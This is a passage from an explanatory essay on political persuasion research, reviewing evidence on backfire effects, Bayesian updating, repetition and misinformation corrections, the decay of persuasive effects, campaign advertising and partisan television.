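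Of the 24 estimated effects, 23 were in the direction of the evidence. This is weaker support than 24 independent tests would give, because many of the estimates come from the same people answering related questions. An average can also hide people who moved away from the evidence. If nine people move two points toward it and one moves five points away, the average still moves toward it.

One way to check for people who move against the evidence is to see whether answers spread out, as they should if some people move the opposite way from the rest. Answers did not spread out on gun control or the death penalty. There were signs that they did on the minimum wage, but that can also happen when everybody moves the same way by different amounts. Guess and Coppock also used a statistical model, which predicted that 93 percent of participants would move in the right direction in response to favourable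 information. *Errata on Guess and Coppock (2020)* reports a figure between 97.7 and 99.6 percent from a rerun of the model. These predictions depend on the characteristics the researchers recorded, so they could still miss a small group that shares some other trait.

### Opposed groups move in the same direction

Coppock draws a general conclusion from these and many other experiments, which he calls "persuasion in parallel". People from opposed groups respond to the same information by moving in the same direction, and by about the same amount. The flat-tax article described earlier is one of his main examples:

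| Readers | Change among Republicans (1–7 scale) | Change among Democrats (1–7 scale) |
|---|---|---|
| Online sample | +1.13 | +0.54 |
| Journalists, lawyers and political staff | +0.52 | +0.29 |

Democrats moved towards the article's position even though a Republican senator had written it. "About the same amount" overstates the similarity, though, since Republicans moved around twice as far in both samples. Coppock accepts that the amounts can differ, and says the strict version of his hypothesis, in which everyone moves equally, is easy to disprove. His evidence is much stronger for the weaker version, that groups rarely move in opposite directions.

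Coppock makes an exception for messages about who supports a policy. When Americans learn that congressional Republicans favour a bill, Republican voters usually like it more and Democratic voters like it less. An argument from a hated source contains both reasons for a policy and information about who supports it, so it can persuade and repel at once. Coppock imagines a progressive whose uncle spends Thanksgiving dinner demanding a wall on the Mexican border. Afterwards the progressive dislikes both the uncle and the wall more, but is slightly more willing to spend money on other kinds of border security.

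The example also shows how people can mistake anger at a message for a sign that it failed to persuade. Coppock thinks several theories that predict backfire make this mistake by assuming that someone who dislikes a message must have rejected it.

Parallel persuasion, in which opposing groups move the same way by similar amounts, leaves the gap between them about as wide as before. If supporters of a policy are at 70 on a 100-point scale and opponents are at 30, an argument that raises everyone's support by five points leaves them 40 points apart. Coppock suspects that groups disagree mainly because they hear different information and follow different leaders.

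Poorly supported information can also persuade people. Coppock says the flat-tax article "lacks strong evidence for its claims", yet it persuaded political professionals. If people can be swayed by an opponent's good arguments, they may also be swayed by bad ones.

### How Bayes' rule weighs new evidence

To decide whether people are changing their minds too little, we need some idea of how far they should move. Bayes' rule gives one answer. It is easiest to use with odds, the chance that a claim is true divided by the chance that it is false:

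odds after = odds before × (probability of the evidence if the claim is true / probability of the evidence if it is false)

Suppose a piece of evidence is three times likelier if a claim is true than if it is false. Someone who gives the claim a 20 percent chance has odds of 0.2 / 0.8 = 0.25. The evidence triples them to 0.75, which is a probability of 0.75 / 1.75, or 43 percent. The same evidence affects other people as follows:

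| Confidence before | Odds before | Odds after | Confidence after | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.0101 | 0.0303 | 2.9% | 1.9 |
| 20% | 0.25 | 0.75 | 43% | 23 |
| 50% | 1 | 3 | 75% | 25 |
| 80% | 4 | 12 | 92% | 12 |

Everyone's odds triple, so everyone's log odds (the logarithm of the odds) rise by the same amount, about 1.1. But in percentage points, the person at 20 percent moves almost twice as far as the person at 80 percent, and the person at 1 percent hardly moves. An observer might call that last person closed-minded, although all four gave the evidence the same weight.

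The difference nearly disappears when the evidence is weak, as it is in most political messages. If the evidence is only 1.25 times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false, the person at 20 percent rises by 3.8 points and the person at 80 percent by 3.3. People on opposite sides who gave weak evidence the same weight would move by similar amounts, roughly as Coppock found.

Bayes' rule also allows a reasonable person to backfire. Imagine that a state broadcaster announces a good harvest. A listener who has no idea how the harvest went thinks the broadcaster would say this with probability 0.4 if it was good and 0.6 if it was bad, because it mostly boasts about food when food is short. The listener's new confidence that the harvest was good is

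(0.5 × 0.4) / (0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.6) = 0.40

The announcement has lowered the first listener's estimate from 50 to 40 percent. A neighbour who trusts the broadcaster, and so reverses the two probabilities, would rise from 50 to 60 percent. Their estimates would move apart even though both heard the same announcement and neither was trying to protect a belief.

Nyhan and Reifler's argument about distrust therefore has a gap. If listeners consider a source worthless, they think it is equally likely to deny a claim whether the claim is true or false, say with a probability of 0.5 in each case. Its denial then leaves their beliefs unchanged, as Nyhan and Reifler assumed. But if listeners think a source tends to say the opposite of the truth, its denials can count as confirmation. Conservative students probably did not think this badly of the Associated Press, the news agency named on the article.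 In the 2006 repeat, Nyhan and Reifler labelled the articles as coming from either the *New York Times* or Fox News, and the label made no detectable difference. This also counts against distrust as the explanation.

### Why bias is hard to tell from distrust

Several findings about motivated reasoning have held up under this testing. People rate unwelcome evidence as weaker. In a 2006 study by the political scientists Charles Taber and Milton Lodge, participants also spent longer reading arguments they disagreed with and put more effort into criticising them. When they could choose what to read, they preferred sources on their own side. Coppock accepts these findings but rejects Taber and Lodge's claim that balanced information made people more extreme. Participants had chosen what to read, so supporters of gun control may have become more supportive because they had read more arguments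 for it.

Coppock also doubts that the surviving findings demonstrate a motive. He imagines a climate sceptic who thinks only 5 percent of studies are good. The sceptic also thinks a good study has a 1 percent chance of concluding that climate change is real, and a bad one a 95 percent chance. If a new study reaches that conclusion, the sceptic can use Bayes' rule to calculate that the chance it is good is about 0.06 percent. If it concludes instead that climate change is a hoax, the chance is 51 percent. The sceptic is badly wrong about the climate, but these ratings follow from the sceptic's existing beliefs and don't require a wish to reach a particular answer. It would also make sense for the sceptic to spend more time criticising the study that looks worse.

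Kunda admitted at the start of the 1990 essay that critics could explain all the earlier evidence for motivated reasoning without mentioning motives. Kunda replied that motives work through ordinary thinking, so the results should look like ordinary thinking. That may be true, but a researcher who can observe only what people read and what they answer still can't tell whether motives were involved.

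Random assignment doesn't solve the problem either, because researchers can randomly choose who reads a correction but not who trusts newspapers. Republicans and Democrats differ in what they want to be true, whom they trust, and what they have already heard. If they react differently to an article, any of these differences could be the reason.

The Bayesian account has the opposite weakness, because it can explain too much. Any change of mind is consistent with Bayes' rule under suitable assumptions about the source. Coppock's example is a conspiracy theorist who watches film of a rocket launch and becomes surer that the moon landings were fake, because he would expect NASA to broadcast faked footage. The theory becomes testable only if researchers limit what people may assume, for example by ruling out the possibility that people treat evidence for a claim as evidence against it. With that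 restriction, the theory predicts that evidence never backfires.

Experimenters can also set the probabilities themselves. In experiments in the 1960s, participants saw balls drawn from one of two urns, one mostly blue and the other mostly red, and judged how likely each urn was to be the source. Their estimates moved in the right direction, but by less than the evidence justified. The participants probably cared little which urn it was, so people can be slow to change their minds even when they have no stake in the answer.

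In several studies, people answered questions about political facts more accurately when they were paid for right answers. This may mean that partisans sometimes give survey answers that support their side even when they know better. But Coppock points out that the money may simply make people try harder.

People's wishes can affect whom they trust, so even a good measure of trust might not settle the question. *Biased Agents, Extreme Beliefs* (2026), a theoretical paper, treats motivated reasoning as a distortion in how informative people think evidence is, which in turn distorts their beliefs. It compares Bayesians, who divide their confidence between competing explanations, with people who adopt whichever explanation fits best.

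Wishful thinking can sway a best-fit thinker much more than a Bayesian. Suppose two explanations start out equally likely, and the evidence has a probability of 0.50 under the first and 0.40 under the second. A Bayesian gives the first a 56 percent chance, while a best-fit thinker accepts it completely. If wishful thinking then lowers the 0.50 to 0.38, the Bayesian's estimate falls to 49 percent, but the best-fit thinker switches to the other explanation. An observer would see someone who sincerely finds the evidence unconvincing, and couldn't tell whether a wish had caused it.

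### Whether people move less when they already know more

Broockman and Kalla (2023), in *When and Why Are Campaigns' Persuasive Effects Small?*, tested two explanations for these small effects against each other in an election. Voters might resist campaign messages out of party loyalty, or they might already know so much about the candidates that one more fact makes little difference.

Suppose a voter's opinion of a politician is the average of everything they have heard. They rate two politicians at 40 out of 100, one based on 99 pieces of information and the other on nine. The voter then learns something new about each, worth 80 points. The familiar politician's rating rises to (99 × 40 + 80) / 100 = 40.4, and the unfamiliar one's to (9 × 40 + 80) / 10 = 44. The second rating moves ten times as far, although the voter is equally open-minded about both.

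Broockman and Kalla showed 291 messages to a total of 113,742 people in four survey experiments, and found that voters were easier to persuade about candidates they knew less about. In the 2020 presidential election, voters knew Joe Biden less well than Donald Trump, the sitting president. Matt Grossmann, who interviewed Kalla about the study, reports in *When Information About Candidates Persuades Voters* that specific information about Biden was especially persuasive. Party loyalty alone doesn't explain this difference, because loyal voters have as much reason to resist messages about one candidate as about the other.

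Comparing the candidates is also better than comparing well-informed voters with poorly informed ones, who differ in many other ways, including how strongly they support a party. But Biden and Trump differed in more than how well voters knew them, and the messages about them may have differed too. The experiments also can't rule out that loyalty weakened every message somewhat. They do support the idea that voters can be hard to persuade on a familiar subject and fairly easy to persuade on a new one. If so, a hostile sender would have the best chance of persuading people on subjects they have heard little about.

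## How long changed beliefs last

In most of the survey experiments described so far, researchers questioned people within minutes of the message. Outside an experiment, people may not act on a new belief for weeks or months. In that time they may hear the claim again, which tends to make it more believable, or read a correction, which usually weakens the belief without removing it. Even if they hear nothing more about the claim, the message's effect may fade.

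### Repeated statements seem truer

In 1977 the psychologist Lynn Hasher and two colleagues asked people to rate the validity of statements such as "Divorce is found only in technically advanced societies", which is false. Two and four weeks later, the same people rated more sets, which mixed new statements with repeated ones. As *That's just like, your opinion, man* recounts, they rated the repeated statements as more valid than the new ones, whether true or false. Psychologists call this the illusory truth effect.

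*Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect* (Ye, Attali and colleagues, 2026) combined 182 studies with 31,184 participants. An earlier review had found that 96 percent of studies of the effect reported a statistically significant result, which suggests that some non-significant results were never published. After adjusting for signs of this bias, Ye and colleagues estimated a standardised effect of 0.37, or about nine points on a 0 to 100 scale if answers have a standard deviation of 25. Most of the studies used trivia, and the effect for news headlines was smaller, at 0.17, or about four points.

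Whether a statement is true usually affects belief in it much more than repetition does. In an experiment reported in *The illusory truth effect leads to the spread of misinformation*, repeating a statement raised its accuracy rating by about 3 points, while true statements scored about 33 points higher than false ones. Further repetitions also add less and less. Hassan and Barber (2021), in *The effects of repetition frequency on the illusory truth effect*, showed people trivia statements up to 27 times. Perceived truth kept rising, but the second encounter raised it the most.

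The usual explanation for the illusory truth effect is that a repeated statement takes less effort to process. People treat that ease as a sign of truth, without noticing that it comes from having read the statement before. This shortcut is often reasonable, since a coherent argument is also easier to follow than a muddled one, as *Repetition increases belief in climate-skeptical claims, even for climate science endorsers* points out. Ye and colleagues describe research that supports this explanation. When participants learned to associate ease with falsehood, the effect reversed.

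A newer theory is that the effect comes from links in memory. Each time someone reads that a company poisoned a river, the company and the river become more closely connected in their mind, so the claim fits better with what they remember. Both explanations could be right, because stronger links would also make the claim easier to process.

Knowing the facts seems to give little protection. Ye and colleagues report that repetition makes claims seem truer even when participants have relevant knowledge or are rewarded for accuracy. The effect also appeared in the climate experiments among people who accept climate science. That doesn't mean they became sceptics, since someone who rates the truth of a claim at 10 out of 100 might rate it at 14 after hearing it again and still reject it. Repetition has no reliable effect on belief in extremely implausible statements.

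People are better protected if they use their knowledge when they first meet a claim. The effect of repetition was only 0.10 when participants judged whether statements were true on first reading them, compared with 0.47 when they simply read them. That protection seems to wear off after about two days. Marking particular statements as false or unreliable worked better, and on average made those statements seem less true when repeated than new ones did. A general warning that some of the statements were false made no clear difference.

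### Corrected information still shapes reasoning

By the time a correction arrives, people may already have used the false information to make sense of an event. Johnson and Seifert studied this with an invented warehouse fire in *Correcting Causal Explanations in Memory* (1993), and published the research more fully in 1994. Students at the University of Michigan read short reports on the fire. An early one mentioned oil paint and gas cylinders in a closet near a short circuit, and a later one said that the closet had been empty. The students then answered questions such as what could have caused the explosions.

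In one experiment, with 81 students, some of those who read the correction also read that investigators had found petrol-soaked rags, which suggested arson. The researchers counted how many answers drew on each explanation:

| What the students read | Answers based on paint and gas | Answers based on arson |
|---|---|---|
| Paint and gas, with no correction | 4.32 | 1.47 |
| Paint and gas, then a correction | 4.14 | 1.33 |
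| Paint and gas, then a correction and signs of arson | 2.60 | 4.00 |
| Signs of arson only | 2.10 | 4.33 |

The correction made almost no difference by itself, although 95 percent of the students who read it recalled it afterwards. When the correction came with another explanation, students relied on the paint and gas only slightly more than those who had never read about them. Psychologists call people's continued reliance on corrected information the continued influence effect.

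It's less clear how many students still believed the paint and gas caused the fire. In another of the experiments, only 13 percent of all the students blamed the paint and gas when the researchers asked directly what was responsible. The scoring was also generous, since an answer that mentioned oil or blamed carelessness could count as relying on the false information.

Forgetting the correction can't explain the effect. *Exploring factors that mitigate the continued influence of misinformation* describes a 1988 study that used an earlier version of the fire story. About 30 percent of participants relied on the false cause after reading the correction, and 97 percent of those participants could recall the correction.

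*Examining the role of information integration in the continued influence effect* compares two explanations. In the first, the false information and its correction compete in memory. Someone explaining the toxic fumes may remember the paint but not that the closet was empty. In the second, people build a mental model of what happened, and a bare denial removes the cause without replacing it. They keep using the false cause because nothing else explains the fire.

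The high rate of recall doesn't rule out the first explanation, because people may remember a correction when a researcher asks about it but not when they are thinking about fumes. The arson result fits the second explanation well, but it could also mean that petrol-soaked rags come to mind more easily than an empty closet. *The continued influence effect and situation models* (2026) reported evidence for a version of the second explanation, in which people fail to update their model of the event.

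False information doesn't always keep influencing people after it is corrected. In *Debriefing works*, researchers showed people fake news stories, explained in detail that the stories were false, and questioned them again a week later. Some participants still had false memories of the events but mostly no longer believed them. Participants also found the debunked stories less believable than new fake ones, even though they had seen the debunked ones before.

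### How much corrections achieve

*Debunking*, a 2017 meta-analysis by Sally Chan and colleagues, combined 52 effects from experiments with 6,878 participants. It compared three groups, one that read misinformation, one that read misinformation followed by a correction, and one that read neither:

| Comparison | Standardised effect |
|---|---|
| Misinformation compared with neither | 2.41 to 3.08 |
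| Correction compared with misinformation alone | 1.14 to 1.33 |
| Misinformation and correction compared with neither | 0.75 to 1.06 |

These effects are far larger than the tenth of a standard deviation that Coppock gives for a typical persuasive message. If answers follow a bell curve, an effect of 2.41 means the average person who read the misinformation believed it more strongly than 99 percent of the people who hadn't read it.

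The effects are so large mainly because of how the experiments are designed. They took place in laboratories, as the Annenberg Public Policy Center noted when it announced the results, and such experiments often use invented events. Nobody has an opinion about a fictional warehouse or any other source of news about it, so nearly everyone who reads about the paint will mention it and hardly anyone else will. Answers within each group are therefore very similar, which makes the standard deviation small and the standardised effect large. For example, if readers average 6 out of 10, non-readers average 1 and the standard deviation is 2, the effect is 2.5 standard deviations.

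The evidence does not show that a false news story moves voters 25 times as far as a political advertisement. These experiments also make corrections look more effective than they would be elsewhere. *Processing of misinformation as motivational and cognitive biases* cites research suggesting that corrections may be 60 percent less effective against real misinformation than against invented misinformation.

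In a second meta-analysis, published in 2023, Chan and Dolores Albarracín concluded that attempts to correct false claims about science were on average unsuccessful. After the researchers fixed some errors in their data, the average effect was 0.11, which is too small to distinguish from zero. Butler, DeGutis and colleagues (2025), in *Corrections are effective for science misinformation*, object that this average mixes how much a correction reduces a false belief with how much of the belief remains.

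Suppose people rate their belief in a false claim at 30 out of 100 at first, 70 after reading misinformation and 50 after a correction. The correction has reduced their belief by 20 points, and 20 points of the misinformation's effect remain. If the reduction counts as +20 and the remainder as −20, the average is zero, although the correction undid half of the misinformation's effect. *Meaningless Means #4* (Simmons, 2025) compares this mistake to averaging the five pounds a dieter has lost with the five they still want to lose, and deciding that the diet did nothing.

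When Simmons separated the two effects in the corrected data, the effect of correction was 0.48 and the effect of misinformation that remained afterward was 0.39. Chan and Albarracín (2025), in their *Reply to* Butler and colleagues, used a slightly different method and give 0.39 for correction alone. They say they never suggested that corrections have no effect. They had combined the two measures partly because only 28 percent of the experiments reported both. The two sets of results also seemed to have opposite publication biases, with failed corrections missing from one and cases where little misinformation persisted missing from the other.

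These are fair reasons for using the combined measure to compare different kinds of correction, which was their main aim. But the measure can't show whether corrections work, because a score of zero means the corrections removed about as much of the misinformation's effect as they left. Simmons also warns against relying on any of these averages, since the studies behind them differ so much.

Various analyses indicate that corrections usually reduce false beliefs but don't eliminate them. *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation*, a 2025 statement from the American Psychological Association, reaches the same conclusion and adds that corrections work best when they explain in detail why a claim is wrong. A correction that only partly works is different from the backfire effect, in which a correction strengthens the false belief.

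### How quickly persuasion fades

In 2006 Gerber and Green, who had run the New Haven canvassing experiment, worked with two colleagues on the Texas governor's re-election campaign. They randomly varied when television advertising began in different parts of the state and how much of it ran, while pollsters interviewed voters every day. The advertisements strongly affected which candidate voters preferred, but the effect faded within days.

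The study that used the flat-tax article described earlier had a very different result. In *The Long-lasting Effects of Newspaper Op-Eds on Public Opinion*, Coppock, Ekins and Kirby (2018) had about 3,570 online participants read one of five opinion articles or none. The articles took two to four minutes to read and immediately moved opinion by 0.43 to 0.92 points on a seven-point scale. About half the effect remained after ten days, and it had hardly fallen further after a month.

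Coppock and colleagues describe this as a shift of about half a point that lasts at least a month. That slightly overstates the shift, because the average immediate effect was about 0.7 points, and half of that is roughly a third of a point. Even a third of a point is remarkable for a single article that participants never saw again.

Other results fall in between. In *Dynamic Persuasion*, Baum, Berinsky and colleagues (2025) showed people partisan news about whether the government should break up large technology companies. People who watched a clip from MSNBC, a left-leaning channel, wanted to break up an average of 0.49 more companies than people who watched a cookery clip, and a week later the difference was still 0.23. In a companion experiment, articles from Fox News initially reduced the number by 0.21, but the effect had almost disappeared a week later. Only about 39 percent of participants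 in that experiment returned for the follow-up, so its later estimates are uncertain.

An effect can shrink because people forget the message, but also because the control group hears the same argument somewhere else.

### When a campaign has to repeat itself

The rate of decay affects how a campaign should spend its money. Suppose a message raises support by four points, and half of whatever is left of the effect disappears every h days. The number h is called the half-life, and after t days the remaining effect is

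4 × 0.5^(t/h)

Imagine that a vote takes place on day 28. The campaign could send one message on day 0, one each on days 0, 7, 14 and 21, or a single message on day 27. If each message adds its full effect to what is left of the earlier ones, the gain on the day of the vote is:

| Half-life | One message on day 0 | Four weekly messages | One message on day 27 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 days | 0.0 points | 0.4 points | 2.8 points |
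| 7 days | 0.3 points | 3.8 points | 3.6 points |
| 28 days | 2.0 points | 10.6 points | 3.9 points |

If a message's effect halves every two days, a single message on the eve of the vote achieves about seven times as much as four weekly ones. The weekly campaign achieves far more if the effect halves every four weeks, because the early messages are still working when people vote.

The effect of the op-eds didn't have a single half-life. If it had halved every ten days, only an eighth would have remained after thirty days, but about half did. The effect looks more like a mixture of one part that faded quickly and another that lasted. A campaign has to keep renewing the part that fades, but it can produce the lasting part by teaching people something once, then move on to another subject.

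The table also assumes that the effects of repeated messages add up in full. If each new message only restores the effect to four points, the weekly campaign gains 0.4, 2.0 and 3.4 points in the three rows, and the single late message gains more in every row.

Baum and colleagues tested whether exposures add up by assigning people partisan articles about legalising marijuana in two successive weeks. No more than 148 people received any one of the nine possible combinations of articles. The margin of error on the difference between two groups of that size is about 0.23 standard deviations. A single Fox News article had moved opinion by only 0.14, so the experiment had little chance of detecting what a second one added.

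Their estimate for the effect of two Fox News articles ranged from almost six times the effect of one article to nearly five times that effect in the opposite direction. They concluded that a decisive experiment would need an unrealistic number of participants, so it remains open whether repeated exposure has a cumulative effect. Of the earlier experiments they review, one found that a second partisan article had an additional but smaller effect, and another found that repetition had no additional effect.

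### Why some effects last longer than others

Coppock and colleagues suggest that the op-eds worked both by priming readers, which means bringing certain considerations to mind, and by giving them new information. Priming fades as people start thinking about other things, but they can retain the information. In the weighted-sum model of attitudes, priming changes the weights and information changes the beliefs. An advertisement that reminds Texans of their governor's best qualities may work mostly by priming, while an article explaining a flat tax may work more by informing readers.

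This would explain why the Texas effects faded and the op-ed effects partly lasted, but nobody has isolated it as the cause. The advertisements were shorter than the articles and concerned a candidate rather than a policy. They also reached people at home, while the researchers paid the online participants to read the articles.

Competing information probably matters too. Baum and colleagues list several subjects on which other researchers found rapid decay, including campaign advertising, climate change and crime. They suggest that effects fade faster when people keep encountering information that conflicts with the original message. Voters hear about their governor all the time, but few will read a second article about funding for Amtrak, the American passenger railway, which was the subject of another op-ed.

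Psychologists proposed in the 1940s that a message from a distrusted source might become more persuasive over time, once people had forgotten where it came from. Baum and colleagues report that more recent research has found this "sleeper effect" only in limited circumstances. If it were common, it would be a serious weakness in epistemic vigilance.

People's own reasoning can also help a belief survive. In *Debunking*, misinformation persisted more, and corrections worked less well, when participants had come up with reasons to support the false claim. Someone who has worked out why the paint must have caused the fire has to give up that reasoning as well as the claim itself. Active reasoning can also support the truth, and some conversations in which AI systems argued against conspiracy theories have had effects that lasted for months.

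## What advertisements, campaigns and news feeds achieve

A message that barely affects each person can still change many minds if enough people see it. To estimate its effect on a whole population, we can multiply the number of people it reaches by its average effect on each of them:

people changed = people reached × effect per person

Suppose a long article raises support for a policy by five percentage points among its 20,000 readers, adding 1,000 supporters. A short video that raises support by only half a point among four million viewers adds 20,000. The article would have to convert all 20,000 of its readers to match the video.

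*For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness*, a 2025 essay, argues that real messages tend to differ more in how many people they reach than in how persuasive they are. Popular online content often reaches tens or hundreds of times more people than typical content, but very persuasive messages are rarely tens of times more persuasive than average ones. Most research measures persuasiveness, so it may be neglecting exposure, the more important factor.

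Likes on X, formerly Twitter, suggest how uneven audiences are. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) collected posts that American users saw from accounts they followed for *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*. The median post had 40 likes, but the mean was 2,781, about 70 times as high, because a few posts had far more likes than the rest, including one with 1.7 million. Likes are only a rough guide to how many people saw a post, but no experiment in this field has found one message 70 times as persuasive as a typical one.

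Multiplying a message's reach by its effect per person is less simple if what makes the message popular also makes it less persuasive. Tucker (2012), in *Ad Virality and Ad Persuasiveness*, randomly showed people either a video advertisement for a product or an unrelated one, then asked what they intended to buy. Videos that had attracted more views online were less effective at making people want the product. If a message puts people off, a larger audience also does the sender more harm.

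### Campaign contact and political advertisements

Kalla and Broockman (2017), in *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections*, combined 40 earlier studies of American campaigns with nine of their own. The campaigns had used letters, phone calls, home visits and advertisements to win votes for a candidate or a cause. The earlier studies gave these average effects:

| Election and timing | Effect on vote (points) | 95% confidence interval |
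|---|---|---|
| General election, contact in the last two months | 0.13 | −0.29 to 0.55 |
| General election, earlier contact, immediate survey | 2.13 | −0.20 to 4.45 |
| General election, earlier contact, later survey | −0.59 | −2.52 to 1.35 |
| Party primaries | 4.51 | −1.40 to 10.42 |
| Ballot measures | 3.23 | 1.44 to 5.03 |

An effect of 0.13 points means that late contact in a general election wins over about one voter in 800. Even at the top of the interval, it wins over about one in 175. Kalla and Broockman conclude that the best estimate is zero.

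They also say that campaigns clearly persuade people in primaries and long before a general election. The table supports this less firmly, because the intervals for both estimates include zero. When one study of several kinds of advertising is left out, the estimate for early contact rises to 3.16 points and its interval excludes zero. The evidence is strongest for ballot measures, in which people vote directly on a law.

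Few earlier studies had measured the effects of face-to-face conversations precisely, so Kalla and Broockman ran experiments with Working America, an organisation that sends canvassers to voters' homes. It first recruited voters for what looked like an unrelated online survey, then sent canvassers to them with either a political message or a placebo message. In four experiments measured in the last two months of the 2016 election, the average effect was about minus a quarter of a point, with a margin of error of around two points. The researchers compared only people who had answered the door, so the result can't be near zero just because nobody was at home.

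The canvassers could persuade people. In a 2015 Democratic primary for mayor of Philadelphia, they raised support for their candidate by about 11 points. In Ohio in late summer 2016, they raised support for the Democratic candidate for the Senate by about six points, but the gain had disappeared by election day. The same approach had no detectable effect, even at first, when they used it closer to the election. The late-summer visits moved the presidential race by only about half a point, perhaps because voters knew much more about Hillary Clinton and Donald Trump than about the candidates for the Senate.

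In *The small effects of political advertising are small* (2020), Coppock, Hill and Vavreck tested 49 advertisements from the 2016 presidential campaign on 34,000 people, in 59 experiments over 29 weeks. They compared people who watched a political advertisement with people who watched one for car insurance. On average, a political advertisement changed ratings of a candidate by 0.049 on a scale from 1 to 5, or about 1.2 points out of 100. It changed people's intended vote by 0.7 percentage points, too little to distinguish from zero.

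Coppock, Hill and Vavreck found little sign that the right advertisement works very well on the right audience. Effects were similarly small for attacks and positive messages, for Democrats and Republicans, and in competitive and uncompetitive states. The largest effect in any week was 0.432 on the five-point scale, according to the *Errata On Coppock, Hill and Vavreck (2020)*. That is almost nine times the average, but with only 1,000 or 2,000 people in each week's sample, chance alone will produce a few large estimates, and looking only at those would greatly exaggerate what advertisements can do.

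The advertisements may still have differed somewhat in effectiveness. Coppock, Hill and Vavreck estimate that the standard deviation of the effects was 0.07. If the effects follow a bell curve, about one advertisement in 40 is roughly four times as effective as the average, and about a quarter slightly harm the side that paid for them. A campaign would benefit from finding out which advertisements work best, but the number of people who see an advertisement varies by much more than a factor of four.

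Coppock, Green and Porter (2022) tested digital advertisements in a field experiment during an election, showing them more than 1.1 million times. The effect on the Democrats' vote share was again small.

Small effects can decide close elections, as Coppock points out in *Political ads have little persuasive power* (2020). George W. Bush won Florida by 537 votes in 2000, and with it the presidency. If 269 of his voters there had switched to Al Gore, Gore would have won. A campaign that converted one in every 800 voters it reached would have needed to reach about 215,000 people to switch that many.

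### Why a near-zero average doesn't mean voters can't be persuaded

A common explanation for small campaign effects is that rival messages cancel each other out. If each party's advertisements win it three points, the result is the same as if neither had advertised, even though both persuaded people. This may well explain why heavy spending by both sides changes so little.

Kalla and Broockman point out that opponents' replies can't explain the results of their experiments. An opponent doesn't know which voters are in the treatment group, so any reply reaches the control group as well. If a leaflet raised a candidate's support by three points among the people who received it, the experiment should detect the difference.

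Competition can also weaken a message by informing voters before it reaches them. Suppose a leaflet states a senator's position on abortion, and learning that position raises the opponent's support by 20 points among people who didn't know it. If 5 percent of recipients didn't know, the leaflet's average effect is 1 point (0.05 × 20). If 40 percent didn't know, the effect is 8 points, even though people are equally open to persuasion in both cases.

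A 2008 campaign in Oregon came close to this example. An abortion-rights group surveyed voters and wrote only to those who shared its position. Many of them didn't realise that their Republican senator did not consistently support abortion rights. Kalla and Broockman report that the letters corrected this belief and moved the vote by 3.9 points. They add that few campaigns could copy the method, since most voters don't answer surveys, and that the few successes close to an election could be flukes.

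An average effect can also be small because people move in opposite directions. In North Carolina in 2016, Working America left flyers attacking the Republican governor over a law that restricted which bathrooms transgender people could use. Black voters seemed to move towards the Democratic candidate and white voters away from him. Coppock, Hill and Vavreck found no large offsetting effects of the presidential advertisements among the groups they compared, so opposite movements probably explain only some of the small averages.

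Kalla and Broockman's explanation is that by the last weeks of a general election, voters have already heard most of what a campaign could tell them and can decide how to vote from the party label beside each name. Party labels don't help voters choose in a primary, where every candidate belongs to the same party, or on a ballot measure, which has no label.

The advertising experiments only partly fit Kalla and Broockman's theory. Effects on vote choice seemed to shrink as the 2016 election approached. But advertisements moved ratings of candidates slightly more in the general election than in the primaries, where the theory predicts larger effects. That difference could be due to chance, so it neither supports nor refutes the theory.

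Most of these experiments also measure the effect of one additional contact, not of a whole campaign. If ten contacts each won 0.13 points and the gains added up, the total would be 1.3 points, although an ordinary experiment couldn't detect any one of them. The experiments by Baum and colleagues couldn't settle whether such effects accumulate.

Campaigns can also gain votes by raising turnout, without changing anyone's preference. Working America raised turnout in North Carolina by nearly two percentage points in an election where its late attempts at persuasion mostly failed. Kalla and Broockman estimate that canvassers gain more votes by urging existing supporters to vote than by trying to convert people.

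### Partisan television

A regular viewer of a television channel sees far more of its messages than a voter sees of any campaign's. Fox News, a conservative American channel, began broadcasting in October 1996, and by November 2000 cable companies in a fifth of American towns carried it. In *The Fox News effect*, DellaVigna and Kaplan (2007) found little pattern in which towns received the channel after allowing for other differences between them, so they could treat its arrival almost as an experiment.

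"The Fox News Effect" compared voting in 9,256 towns and found that Fox News raised the Republican share of the presidential vote by 0.4 to 0.7 percentage points. It estimates that the channel persuaded between 3 and 28 percent of its viewers to vote Republican. The range is wide mainly because any persuasion rate depends on how many people are counted as reached.

Martin and Yurukoglu's *Bias in Cable News* relies on the fact that a channel's position in the cable line-up affects how much people watch it. The paper estimates that Fox News raised the Republican vote by 0.3 points among viewers whom its position led to watch an average of 2.5 more minutes a week. So large an effect from so little television is easier to explain if a few people did most of the extra viewing. If one person in 100 watched about four more hours a week and the rest watched no more than before, the channel would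 have converted about 30 percent of those heavier viewers. That would be far more than any leaflet achieves, though it could be the result of years of viewing.

In 2020, Broockman and Kalla ran a field experiment on partisan television, published as *Consuming Cross-cutting Media Causes Learning and Moderates Attitudes* (2025). They recruited 763 regular Fox News viewers, almost all conservative, who said they watched the channel about 14 hours a week. For nearly four weeks that September, the researchers offered 304 of them $15 an hour to watch the rival channel CNN, and quizzed them on its programmes to make sure they did. This group watched an average of 5.8 hours of CNN a week, according to Yale Alumni Magazine's *Changing the channel*.

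*On media diets, partisan filtering, and getting uncomfortable* (2022), an article in the Columbia Journalism Review, gives some of the differences between this group and the viewers who received no payment to switch. Those paid to watch CNN were:

- 13 points less likely to agree that Black Lives Matter activists would shoot many more police officers if Joe Biden won
- 11 points less likely to say that the president should focus on violent protesters more than on the coronavirus
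- 10 points less likely to believe that Biden's supporters were happy when someone shot a police officer

These are large effects on people who had strong opinions and good reason to distrust CNN. But EGAP's *Priority Theme Spotlight* reports that watching CNN lowered participants' ratings of Trump on a feeling "thermometer" by only three points and had no detectable effect on how they voted. Their party loyalty and views on climate change hardly moved either. Someone with many reasons to vote for Trump can drop one or two and still vote for him.

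Broockman and Kalla attribute the changes to what each channel leaves out, which they call "partisan coverage filtering". That month CNN concentrated on the pandemic, while Fox News concentrated on racial protests and said little about how high American infection rates were. Both channels do this. Kalla says that Fox News gave about 15 times as much coverage as CNN to the Abraham Accords, agreements between Israel and several Arab states. Epistemic vigilance gives viewers little protection against this filtering, because they can't examine facts that nobody mentions to them.

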